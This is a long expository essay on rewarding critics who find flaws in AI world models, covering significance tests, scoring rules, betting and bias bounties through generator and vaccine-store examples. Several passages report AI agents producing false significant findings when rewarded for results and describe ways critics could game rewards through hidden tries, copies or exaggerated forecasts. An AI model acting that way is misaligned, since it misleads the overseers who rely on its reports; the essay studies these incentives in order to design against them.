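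Finding a bad group can be very hard. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that this task is equivalent to agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best rule in a class when no rule fits perfectly. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), estimating how far a given model is from multicalibration can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated model from scratch. But checking one named group only requires counting, so it makes sense to reward critics for searching and have whoever rewards them check the groups they name.

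The payer could also run some searches itself. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a test by Feng and colleagues that scans all the subgroups in the audit data without a preset list. Critics would then be most useful for groups that depend on information missing from the log. They could define these groups in words. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) has a language model answer questions about each case to decide which groups it belongs to. The payer would then have to make sure that nobody chose the group labels to fit the outcomes.

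The size of the reward also needs care, because the formula above averages over all cases. A severe error in a small group therefore adds little to the score, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out. The model understates each generator's risk by 29 percentage points on cold days and overstates it by one point on mild days, but mild days are 29 times as common, so both errors get the same score. Anyone setting rewards who cares about blackouts should divide the score by the size of the group, or weight the error by the harm it could cause.

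### Uncounted tries

The Bonferroni correction works only if the payer knows how many statistics the critic tried. A critic with access to the log could test 10,000 statistics privately and submit the best 20.

CriticAL's low false alarm rate isn't very reassuring, because its language model never saw the data and wasn't rewarded for significant results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

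AI agents don't always behave this way. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), telling two agents to look for results that supported a hypothesis barely changed their estimates, though it changed one agent's verdict. But rewarding significant results would favour the critics who search hardest for them.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require the agent to report its tries. Suppose an agent reports a p-value of *u*. The payer reruns the agent on many random subsamples of the data and notes how often it chooses the same analysis again. Let *a*₁ be that frequency on subsamples where the analysis gives a p-value of *u* or less, and *a*₀ the frequency on the rest. The corrected p-value is

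$$\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

If the agent chooses the analysis as often on favourable subsamples as on the others, the p-value stays the same. GPT-6-Luna chose it again on about 10% of the favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the others, which raises a reported p-value of 0.01 to about 0.25.

In their simulations, this cut the false positive rate from 98% to 5%, using 640 reruns per finding. It also made real effects harder to detect. With 240 reruns, the corrected test detected an effect 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test planned in advance. The method requires that the payer can reset and rerun the agent, and that the agent's way of choosing analyses stays stable. That may suit a critic in training, but probably not an outside team that won't hand over its system.

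A simpler approach is to make critics commit to a statistic, then test it on data they have never seen. The payer must still count every submission from every critic. Otherwise an operator could run 1,000 copies of a critic, each with one submission, and about 50 would pass a 5% test even if the model were perfect.

Charging for each test is another option. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug company that pays $10m for a trial with a 5% chance of approving a useless drug. A company with a useless drug expects to lose $5m if approval is worth $100m, but to gain $40m if approval is worth $1bn. A fee therefore deters critics who know that their objection is false only if the significance threshold is no higher than the fee divided by the reward. With a £10 fee and a £1,000 reward, that limit is 1%.

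Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021) use similar reasoning in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* to work out when a correction is necessary. In their model, the Bonferroni correction is right if one fixed cost covers any number of tests, and no correction is needed if the cost rises in proportion to the number of tests. The model assumes that researchers choose their tests before seeing the data, so charging a fee doesn't remove the need for them to do so. Another problem arises if a critic can keep collecting data until it gets a significant result. This is one reason to consider basing payments on betting scores, as Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) do in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*.

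### Harmless errors and rare events

A p-value doesn't measure how much an error matters. Suppose each generator fails on 1.1% of storm days instead of the 1% in the world model. If failures were independent, the chance of a double failure would still be about 0.012%, far below the 0.1% safety limit. But a national log of a million generator-days would contain about 11,000 failures instead of 10,000, and the p-value would be below 10⁻²⁰. Since every world model is slightly wrong somewhere, a payer with enough data could go bankrupt rewarding critiques of harmless errors.

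One remedy is to ignore discrepancies below a set size. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) accepts that a model reproduces a statistic if more than 97.5% of the simulated discrepancies fall within 0.05 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. That tolerance may be reasonable for average behaviour in a psychology experiment, but it is far too loose for the generators. A 0.01% chance of a double failure differs from a 0.3% chance by only 0.0029, so a model that mistook one for the other would pass. The payer needs to set the tolerance small enough that an error within it couldn't change the safety verdict.

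Rare events cause the opposite problem, because a serious error may never become statistically significant. In the generator example, a hospital with twenty storm days a year would need fifty years to collect data on 1,000 of them, and a critic who was right would still have a 42% chance of getting no reward. Fifty hospitals could collect that much data in one year, but it could be pooled only if their generators had the same weakness. Data can be even scarcer when a critique concerns a subgroup. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) first checks whether each group has enough data to test. This is statistically sensible, but under such a rule critics would get no reward for warnings about groups that fail the check.

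Extreme overconfidence is easier to penalize. If the model had put the chance of a double failure at one in a million per storm day, a single double failure in 1,000 storm days would have a p-value of 0.001, or 0.02 after correction for 20 tests. But the critic would still have to wait for a double failure to happen.

### A misfit without a cause

A statistically significant result may not show what is wrong with the model, even when it concerns something important. Three double failures are strong evidence that the failures are not independent, but overload would explain them as well as cold would. A critic with the wrong theory could submit the same count as a critic with the right one and earn the same payment.

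Sometimes the statistic suggests a repair. *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a check for skew, which can suggest replacing a symmetric distribution with a skewed one. Similarly, the cold-day count is more helpful than the count of double failures because it shows that the risk varies with temperature. A payer could offer more for statistics that compare groups in this way, but a comparison can't prove the cause. For instance, severe cold might coincide with heavy demand for electricity, and the demand might be stopping the generators.

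More data of the same kind may not show which theory is right. Prystawski and colleagues ran their system three times on human participants, and the best theories from the runs made similar predictions. Two runs produced theories in which people compare a sequence with a mental picture of randomness, while the third produced one in which people weigh the probability that a fair coin generated it.

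## Scoring a critic's rival probability forecasts

A critic can also challenge a world model with a rival forecast, which is its own probability for an event the model has also forecast. Once the outcome is known, the payer scores both forecasts and pays the critic the difference. Unlike a significance test, this method needs no threshold for deciding whether to pay the critic, and a critic that invents a disagreement should expect to lose money.

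### Paying the difference in score

Suppose the world model gives outcome *i* a probability of *pᵢ* and the critic gives it *qᵢ*. Under the logarithmic score, the critic's payment if *i* happens is

$$b\,(\ln q_i - \ln p_i) = b\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where *b* is the amount of money per unit of score. If the result is negative, the critic owes that sum to the payer. A critic with nothing to add can repeat the model's forecast and get exactly zero.

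If the critic's true belief is *c*, it expects a payment of *b* Σ *cᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*). The critic can't change the model's forecast, so it can raise this sum only by raising its own expected score, which is highest when it reports what it believes. The most it can expect is therefore

$$b\sum_i c_i \ln\frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

Statisticians call this sum, without the *b*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the critic's belief from the model's forecast. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise, so an honest critic expects to profit from any disagreement.

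In the vaccine store, the model gives the compressor a 2% chance of breaking down each week and the critic gives it 10%. If *b* is £1,000, the critic expects to earn £84 a week. If the model's 2% is right, the critic loses £51 a week on average. If the truth is 10% but the critic says 20%, it still earns £48 a week on average, because the logarithmic score counts 20% as closer to the truth than 2%. So the payer rewards critics for improving on the model, even when their own forecasts are wrong.

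The payer has to be able to collect what critics owe. Otherwise, a critic that privately agrees with the model's 2% can report 90%, expect to earn £76 a week on average from the occasional breakdown, and pay nothing in the weeks without one. Requiring a deposit would prevent this. When the payment is a training reward, the developer can make it negative.

### Several critics, one subsidy

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, extended score differences to any number of forecasters. His market scoring rule keeps one current forecast, which anyone may replace. Whoever replaces it receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. For a world model, the opening forecast would be the model's.

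Suppose one critic raises the chance that both hospital generators fail on a storm day from the model's 0.01% to 0.1%, and another raises it to 0.3%. With *b* at £1,000, the payments for that day are:

| | If both fail | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Critic who moves the forecast to 0.1% | £2,300 | −£0.90 |
| Critic who moves it to 0.3% | £1,100 | −£2.00 |
| Total cost to the payer | £3,400 | −£2.90 |

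The middle forecast cancels out, so the total reward depends only on the opening and final forecasts. A thousand critics together earn no more than a single critic who makes the same overall change, and a critic who copies the current forecast earns nothing.

The cost also has a ceiling. A logarithmic score can't rise above zero, so the payer never owes more than −*b* ln *pᵢ*, which is £9,210 for a double failure. Hanson shows that a payer who believes the opening forecast expects to pay at most −*b* Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* on average, or about £1 a storm day here. If the true chance of a double failure is 0.3%, the average could reach £28, but only if the critics knew in advance which days would bring one. If the model gives an outcome zero probability, the cost has no ceiling, so the payer should keep paying a fixed sum for counterexamples of that kind.

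The logarithmic version is well suited to arguments about a model's structure. A critic can raise the forecast probability that the second generator fails, given that the first has failed, from 1% to 30%. Hanson proves that this bet leaves the first generator's 1% unchanged, and that among scoring rules for three or more outcomes only the logarithmic one has this property. To keep the second generator's overall rate at 1%, the critic would also have to lower its probability of failing when the first one works to about 0.7%. Hanson also shows that taking bets on every combination of events costs the payer no more than taking bets on the individual events. The payer can therefore reward critics for finding false assumptions of independence without a larger subsidy, although the computation may become intractable with many variables.

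The payer still has to choose *b*, and the LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests that it should reflect how important the question is. If *b* is the same for every question, a critic who corrects each generator's failure rate from 1% to 1.1%, a harmless error, earns only about 5p per generator-day, but that adds up to £49,000 over a national log of a million generator-days. The critic who is right about double failures would earn, on average, about £7,300 over 1,000 storm days. A payer who cares about blackouts should therefore set *b* far lower for single failures than for double ones.

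### Betting at the model's own odds

*The language of betting as a strategy for statistical and scientific communication* (Shafer, 2019) treats a probability model as an offer to sell bets. The critic picks any payoff that can't be negative and buys it for its expected value under the model. The critic's betting score is the factor by which the bet multiplies the critic's money.

If the model is right about the generators, a ticket that pays £1 after a double failure is worth £0.0001. The critic divides its money according to its own probabilities, with 0.3% on a double failure and 99.7% on the alternative. A double failure then multiplies its money by 0.003/0.0001, or 30. Any other storm day multiplies it by 0.997/0.9999, or about 0.997. These factors are likelihood ratios. Shafer shows that the factors are always likelihood ratios because every bet implies a rival forecast, even if the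 bettor had none in mind.

If the critic reinvests everything after each storm day, the factors multiply, and the logarithm of its wealth is the running total of the score differences. A large total is evidence against the model because of an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If a critic starts with £1, and *Mₜ* is its wealth after *t* days, then under the model's own probabilities

$$P\left(\sup_t M_t \ge \alpha\right) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

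If the model is right, the critic's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20 and at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching £1,000.

The critic can stop early because of the word "ever". If the model is right, every bet is fair, so no plan for when to stop can raise the critic's expected wealth above £1. A critic that plans to stop at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting there, since a higher chance would put its expected wealth above £1. An ordinary p-value lacks this protection, because someone who keeps checking it as data arrive can wait for a lucky run. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 56% of psychologists admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after looking at their results.

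The critic's bets can also cover different subjects from one day to the next. Shafer imagines doubting a weather forecaster who decides on a whim whether to forecast rain or temperature. Someone who turns $1 into $1,000 by betting against these forecasts has convincing evidence against the forecaster, even if they didn't plan the bets in advance. The critic only has to declare each bet before the outcome and never risk more than it has.

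Betting also helps with a weakness of significance tests, which are easy to exploit by trying many times and not counting the failures. Shafer describes a scientist who stakes $1 on each of 20 tests at the 5% level, loses the first 19 and receives $20 on the last. She staked $20 in total, so her overall betting score is 1, which is no evidence. Similarly, an operator who runs 1,000 copies of a critic against a correct model has to fund 1,000 stakes, and on average gets back no more than the total staked.

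However, paying the critic its final wealth in cash would be a mistake, because a critic maximizing its expected income would bet everything on a double failure, which returns 10,000 times the stake at the model's odds. It would expect to multiply its money by 30, but would go bankrupt on 99.7% of storm days. Paying the logarithm of the wealth removes this incentive, since the logarithm is again the score difference.

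### Twenty years of storms

If the critic is right about the generators, the logarithm of its wealth grows by an average of

$$0.003 \ln 30 + 0.997 \ln \frac{0.997}{0.9999} \approx 0.0073$$

per storm day. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so reaching a factor of 20 takes about 410 storm days. At twenty storm days a year, that is more than 20 years.

The critic's money grows very unevenly. It shrinks by about 0.3% on almost every storm day and is multiplied by 30 after a double failure. There is a 34% chance of a double failure in the first 140 storm days, which would take the critic past 20. If the first one comes later, the critic needs at least one more. The chance that it has reached 20 passes 50% at about day 450. If the model is right, the chance of ever reaching 20 is about 2%. This is below the 5% limit from Ville's inequality because a critic that reaches 20 usually jumps well past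 it.

A critic can show sooner that its forecasts are better if it also forecasts events other than the double failures. Suppose severe cold causes the double failures, as in the earlier case where the generators never fail on milder storm days.

| What the critic forecasts | Average growth per storm day | Storm days to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether both generators fail | 0.0073 | 410 |
| How many fail | 0.0083 | 363 |
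| How many fail, given the temperature | 0.071 | 42 |

The critic that uses temperature needs about two years instead of twenty, but it takes a risk on its theory. If the real cause is overload, the generators will sometimes fail on mild days, and a critic that gave those failures probability zero will lose everything when one happens. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". A critic that gave failures on mild days a probability of 0.1% would not lose everything if one happened, and it would still need only about 43 storm days if its theory was right.

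A forecast can distinguish two explanations that predict the same number of double failures, as long as the log contains a variable on which they differ. If it doesn't, running an experiment may distinguish them much faster than waiting for storms.

### Can an ignorant critic earn the reward?

Several theorems suggest that a payer should not trust a critic just because the critic's forecasts, judged on their own, pass a test such as a calibration check. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) summarises the results. Foster and Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can produce forecasts that are calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing them partly at random in a way that corrects for past errors. Later papers extended this to a broader class of tests, and Sandroni proved that such a forecaster can pass any test that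 reliably passes people who know the true probabilities.

These theorems assume that the test must work for every possible pattern of events, and that the ignorant forecaster can randomise and has unlimited computing power. Some researchers have avoided the result by restricting the possible patterns or limiting the forecaster's computing power.

Another option is to compare two forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simple test based on reputation can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. Kavaler and Smorodinsky point out that the exception is when the ignorant forecaster's predictions are close to the informed one's, but then picking the wrong forecaster would hardly matter to a payer.

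A second forecaster can reveal flaws that are hidden in the record of outcomes alone. Suppose a coin toss each night decides whether the next day's chance of rain is 10% or 90%. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and no record of rain alone could expose them, since it looks just like the record of a place where the chance really is 50% every day. But a rival who knows the result of each toss would multiply their money by 20 in about eight days by betting against the 50% forecasts.

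Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed a different comparison, the cross-calibration test, which Kavaler and Smorodinsky also describe. It groups days by the combination of all the experts' forecasts, such as all the days when one expert gave a 50% chance of rain and the other 90%, and checks how often it rained on those days. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, whatever the others forecast. If such an expert is present, an ignorant one can pass only for a set of processes that is "small" in a topological sense. The test needs an infinite run of data, so it is more useful as theory than as a payment rule.

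Kavaler and Smorodinsky ask which comparison a payer should use, and start from three requirements:

- The test must be anonymous, so that swapping the forecasters' names swaps the verdict.
- It must be error-free. Roughly, neither forecaster should think it likely that the test will strongly favour the other.
- It must be reasonable. If something happens that one forecaster thought much more likely than the other did, that forecaster must have some chance of coming out ahead.

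They prove that essentially only one test meets all three. It gives each forecaster a share of the verdict proportional to the probability that forecaster assigned to everything that has happened so far. The ratio of the shares is the likelihood ratio, so a critic that has multiplied its money by 20 has a share of 20/21, or about 95%.

For world models, the critic and the model are the two forecasters. The main limitation of the theorems on comparison is that they can't guarantee that either forecaster is informed. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give the example of a fair coin, where one forecaster insists that the probability of heads is 60% and another insists on 10%. The test will favour the 60% forecaster, though both are wrong. A critic that wins its bets has therefore shown that its forecasts are better than the model's, but the payer still can't conclude that a model repaired to match those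 forecasts is safe.

### Committing to numbers

The likelihood ratio requires a probability from both sides, so the payer can't score a critic who says only that the generators' failures aren't independent. This excludes some useful critics, such as a model that flags a possible flaw but can't identify it. But a critic that is unsure of the exact probability can still bet, with a modest penalty, by splitting its stake among several alternatives, as Ramdas and colleagues describe. If it thinks the chance of a double failure is 0.1%, 0.3% or 1%, it could put a third of its money on each. If 0.3% is right, the critic will always have at least a third of what it would have had by betting only on 0.3%, and the delay is about 150 storm days at most.

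A payer who pays for score differences can't give authors a positive reason to report a range of probabilities while keeping everyone else honest. Suppose a model says that a pump fails in 1% to 5% of weeks. The payer needs a score for this range, say *x* if the pump fails and *y* if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, a single forecast of *p* gets scores of ln *p* and ln(1 − *p*), whose exponentials add up to 1. If *eˣ* + *eʸ* also equals 1, the range gets the same scores as some single probability. If the sum is less than 1, some single probability scores better whether or not the pump fails. If it is more than 1, some forecasters with a precise belief would do better by pretending to have a range. A similar argument applies to other continuous proper scores.

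Betting works better here. Ramdas and colleagues measure the evidence against a set of probabilities by imagining a separate betting game against each one and taking the lowest wealth across the games. If the critic believes the pump fails in 8% of weeks, it can bet against the top of the range, 5%. Its money is multiplied by 1.6 when the pump fails and shrinks by about 3% when it doesn't. The bet is fair if the true rate is 5% and unfavourable if it is lower, so the critic can't expect to gain if the true rate is anywhere in the range. If the true rate is 8%, the critic's money reaches 20 times its starting amount after about 370 weeks.

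The payer must not wait for each outcome and then compare the critic's forecast with whichever forecast in the range scores best. If the payer used 5% in weeks when the pump fails and 1% in all other weeks, even a critic who was right about the 8% would lose money over time. If the range includes the critic's own forecast, the critic can't expect to profit from any bet, so a wide range protects an author from bets as well as from counterexamples.

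### Rare events, easy questions and big prizes

A critic that is right about a rare event still loses money most of the time. With *b* at £1,000, the generator critic owes £2.90 after each ordinary storm day. In the 94% of years with no double failure, it ends up owing £58, although it earns an average of £7.31 per storm day in the long run. An operator judged on annual results would probably switch the critic off. The wait is much longer for still rarer events. If the model's probability is one in a million and the true probability is one in 100,000, a critic that knows the true probability needs more than 200,000 storm days, or over 10,000 years, to reach a factor of 20.

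Critics may also pick the questions that suit them. If the payer ranked them by raw score, critics could do well by forecasting only near-certainties. Using the difference between the critic's score and the model's removes this advantage, because a critic can't earn much by agreeing with a model that is already right. Ranking by average difference, however, can favor critics who answer few questions. According to the forecasting site Metaculus, one entrant in an early 2026 tournament for AI forecasters had an average high enough for the top five with only 51 answers. It finished 41st because Metaculus ranks entrants by total score, to encourage them to answer more questions.

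Even with totals, critics will favor questions that let them earn money quickly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts on prediction-market questions, found that forecasters did best relative to the market price where the price was closest to 50%. Critics may therefore focus on events with probabilities near 50% and neglect unlikely disasters. The payer could set a larger *b* for the events on which the safety specification depends, or require critics to forecast all of them.

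Prizes for the best forecaster distort forecasts. Suppose twenty critics believe that the vaccine store's compressor has a 10% chance of breaking down this week, and the best score wins the whole prize. If they all say 10%, they tie, and each gets a twentieth. A critic that says 50% instead wins the whole prize if the compressor breaks down, so it expects a tenth of the prize, twice its share from a tie. Scoring many weeks together reduces the benefit of exaggerating but doesn't remove it. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, came much closer to paying everyone their score. Its human entrants shared a $5,000 prize in proportion to their points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

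### How well AI systems forecast

This is of little use unless AI critics can forecast well, and they have improved quickly. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best AI score fell from 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 to 0.102 for one tested a year later. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017.

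The institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that, by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat.

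Metaculus avoids this problem by giving AI systems and professional forecasters the same questions at the same time and hiding the professionals' answers from the AI systems. The team of the ten best AI entrants finished 20 points per question behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.3 points behind in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was 0.3 points by that summer, well within the noise. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

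But a critic has to beat the forecast it is given, which is a different task from matching a human expert. Dominus provides the closest evidence. For some questions, ForecastBench shows entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The due-date price is slightly more accurate than the one entrants saw, but about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the older price would have. Under a score-difference rule, those entrants would have earned nothing or owed money. The benchmark's own baseline models would also have scored better by copying the price than by adjusting it.

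This result may understate how well critics would do against world models. A market price combines the knowledge of many people with money at stake, while a world model may contain a false assumption that nobody has checked, which might make it much easier to beat. Still, the result suggests that many AI critics would make a good forecast worse, and that reward schemes should let them abstain.

Some forecasters have made money betting against real markets. The Hindustan Times article describes an AI system from the company FutureSearch that had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where it disagreed with prices. That is a betting score of 1.06, which is almost no evidence against the prices. A developer at another forecasting company turned $35 into $1.94m in seven months, a factor of about 55,000. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it was the sixth-best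 return in the history of the exchange, and anyone weighing it against the prices would also have to count the stakes of everyone who tried and lost.

World models also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if an AI system takes a certain action, and AI systems have less of a record on these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article appeared. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement, but thought that AI systems were still behind the best humans on such questions.

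Predicting the effect of an action is even harder. Suppose the hospital's AI system turns on the generator-house heaters only on the coldest nights. The log will then show more double failures when the heaters are on. A critic who forecasts that pattern will score well, but a payer who took the forecast as evidence that heaters cause failures would be badly misled. The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. A hospital can't rerun a winter this way. If its AI system never turns the heaters on, a forecast of their effect never resolves, and the payer would need another way to score it.

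## Paying critics for a better rival model

A critic who wins bets against a world model shows that its probabilities are poor, but someone still has to repair the model. Another kind of payment rule rewards the critic for supplying the repair too, as a rival model that can replace all or part of the original. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) worked out such a rule in detail in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*. They designed it for companies that pay outsiders to find groups of people for whom a trained model makes avoidable mistakes, but the mathematics applies to any predictive model and any group of cases.

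### A group and a model that does better on it

The critic submits two programs. The first, *g*, tests whether a case belongs to a certain group. The second, *h*, is a rival model that makes predictions for cases in that group and may be useless everywhere else.

Let *L*(*f*, *g*) be the average loss of the existing model *f* on the group, where the loss is a penalty between 0 and 1 for each prediction, such as the squared error. Let μ_g be the group's share of all cases. The pair (*g*, *h*) is a (μ, Δ)-certificate of sub-optimality if

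$$\mu_g \ge \mu \quad \text{and} \quad L(f, g) \ge L(h, g) + \Delta$$

In words, the group makes up at least a fraction μ of the cases, and the rival's average loss on that group is lower by at least Δ.

In the hospital example, each generator fails on 30% of severely cold storm days, but the world model puts the probability at 1%. A critic submits "storm days below −15 °C" as the group and a constant forecast of 30% as the rival. On those days the squared error averages 0.294 for the world model and 0.21 for the rival, so Δ is 0.084. Multiplying by the group's share of 1/30 gives a μΔ of 0.0028.

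The critic has to supply a rival model, rather than just name a group on which the model does badly, because the rival proves that a better prediction is possible. High error alone doesn't prove this, since some cases are hard for every model. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of blurry images, which no model may be able to classify well. Cold storm days are similar. Even after the repair, the error on them is 0.21, compared with zero on mild days, because the temperature alone doesn't reveal which cold days will bring a failure. A payer who rewarded critics for finding high error would keep paying for cold days indefinitely.

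The critic also has to define its set of cases with a rule instead of listing them. Otherwise it could list the days on which a generator happened to fail, submit a rival model that always predicts failure, and get a perfect score.

The theory behind the rule concerns Bayes optimal models, which make the best possible prediction for each case from the information recorded about it. A model is Bayes optimal exactly when no certificate against it exists. There is also an approximate version. Call *f* ε-Bayes optimal if, for every group *g* and every rival *h*,

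$$L(f, g) \le L(h, g) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_g}$$

A certificate with μΔ greater than ε exists if and only if *f* falls short of this standard. So a payer who accepts only certificates doesn't miss any large, avoidable loss, provided that average loss is what matters.

### Repairing the model and capping the bill

When the payer accepts a certificate, a program updates the model automatically. The new model uses *h* for cases in the group and the old model for everything else:

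$$f_{t+1}(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \\ f_t(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Predictions outside the group don't change, so the overall loss falls by at least μΔ. The loss can't go below zero, so if every accepted certificate has a μΔ of at least ε, there can be at most *L*(*f*₀)/ε updates, where *f*₀ is the original model.

The same argument limits the total the payer can owe. Suppose the payer offers £1m per unit of μΔ and the original model has a loss of 0.28. The loss falls in proportion to each payment, so the total can't exceed £280,000, however many critics take part. If the payer rewarded Δ alone, this limit wouldn't hold, because a critic could divide one group into a hundred smaller ones and collect the full amount for each.

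Groups can overlap, so one repair may undo another. A rival for storm days with old fuel, for example, might do worse than the previous model on days that were also cold. To prevent this, the program keeps every earlier version of the model. After each update, it checks whether an earlier version did better on any group critics have already named, and if so, it uses that version for the group's cases. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the loss on a named group *g* then stays within ε/μ_g of the best that any earlier version achieved, where μ_g is the group's share of all cases. This bound is weak for small groups. If ε is 0.1 and the group is one case in thirty, ε/μ_g is 3, but no loss can be greater than 1.

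### Reusing the held-out data

The payer estimates μ and Δ from held-out data, which critics never see. But each verdict reveals a little about those data, so a critic who submits thousands of variations could learn which variations happen to fit the data.

Globus-Harris and colleagues limit the leak by telling critics only whether a submission succeeded. The payer accepts a submission if its measured μΔ is at least three-quarters of ε, and stops after about 2/ε acceptances. With *U* submissions, there are then at most about *U*^(2/ε) possible sequences of verdicts, and the sample has to be large enough to be reliable for all of them at once. A sufficient size is

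$$n \ge \frac{65 \ln(2U/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted certificate then has a true μΔ of at least ε/2, and every rejected one has a true μΔ below ε.

For a threshold of 0.1, 1,000 submissions and an error probability of 0.05, this comes to about 690,000 cases. Allowing a million submissions raises it only to about 1.1 million, so the payer can accept submissions from many critics. Critics can also try any number of models on their own data, which removes much of the problem of uncounted tries. The threshold affects the sample size much more than the number of submissions does, since halving it multiplies the number of cases by eight. Adding random noise to the check would reduce the requirement by a factor of √(1/ε), or about three at a threshold of 0.1.

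### Census data and student critics

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the method on US census data from four states, with tasks such as predicting employment in New York and income in Oregon. They started with a deliberately crude model, a decision tree with a single split. They then submitted eleven groups based on race, sex and age, each with a larger tree trained only on its members, and used a fifth of the data for checking.

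Once the program had added a group, that group's error on the held-out data never rose. But the error could still rise for groups that nobody had submitted yet. In Oregon, the updates for young and middle-aged people significantly increased the error for the group that included Native Americans. In New York, changing the order of submission changed which groups the checker accepted. The final overall errors differed by only 0.0004, but the error for Black people differed by 0.065.

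Eighty-three students at the University of Pennsylvania formed 36 teams in spring 2022 and looked for improvements to similar models. They received no money, but the results of one of the most successful teams show what the payments would have been at £1m per unit.

| Group | Share of people | Error before | Error after | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 52% | 28.7% | 17.3% | £59,300 |
| Women | 48% | 27.2% | 16.6% | £50,500 |
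| Next 12 groups together | varies | varies | varies | £2,800 |
| Cases picked by a program trained on the model's errors | 0.09% | 56% | 32% | £200 |

The first two updates would have earned 97% of the money, mostly because the starting model was so crude. The last update made the largest improvement within its group but would have earned almost nothing.

The organisers left out the protections for reusing held-out data, so some of the later gains may come from overfitting. But a payer who required the formal guarantee with a threshold of 0.1 would have rejected all fifteen updates, because even the update for men had a μΔ of only 0.059.

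In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) ran a larger contest with 139 students, who earned points in proportion to how much they reduced a shared model's error. The teams submitted 6,914 pairs, and the checker accepted 20 updates. One team's automated search produced nearly half of the pairs and accidentally blocked the queue for everyone else. The organisers now recommend limiting daily submissions, and raising rewards over time because improvements become harder to find. Even with rising rewards, the payer's total bill would be capped as long as the rate per unit has a maximum.

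In both contests, purely automated searches did worse than approaches that used people's knowledge of the subject. That may no longer hold, since current AI critics can supply that knowledge themselves.

### Small errors with large consequences

The generator example exposes a serious weakness of this rule for safety. Suppose the critic corrects the chance of a double failure from the world model's 0.01% to the true 0.3%. If the model and the rival give the same probability for every storm day, the expected squared error falls by

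$$(0.003 - 0.0001)^2 \approx 0.0000084$$

At £1m per unit, a critic earns £8.40 for showing that the hospital's safety certificate is wrong, but £10,000 for correcting the estimated chance that a storm lasts past midnight from 50% to 60%.

The payer probably couldn't confirm the £8.40 improvement anyway. With ε set that low, the formula requires more than a billion billion storm days. This is a worst-case figure for any loss between 0 and 1, and a test designed for rare events needs far fewer, as the significance tests on 1,000 storm days showed. But at any practical threshold, the world model's forecast of double failures would count as approximately optimal under the theory.

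The logarithmic score treats rare events much better. Under it, the midnight correction is worth less than three times as much as the generator correction, instead of 1,200 times. However, the framework requires losses between 0 and 1, and logarithmic losses have no upper limit. The payer could forbid probabilities below 0.01% and rescale the score, but the formula would still require more than a trillion storm days.

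Another remedy is to weight errors by the harm they could cause. The payer should attach the weight to the question, so that the forecast of a double failure counts for more on every storm day, whether or not one happens. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 only when a double failure happens would make the score improper. A critic who believes the chance is 0.3% would then do best to report 75%, because missing a double failure is penalized so much more than a false alarm.

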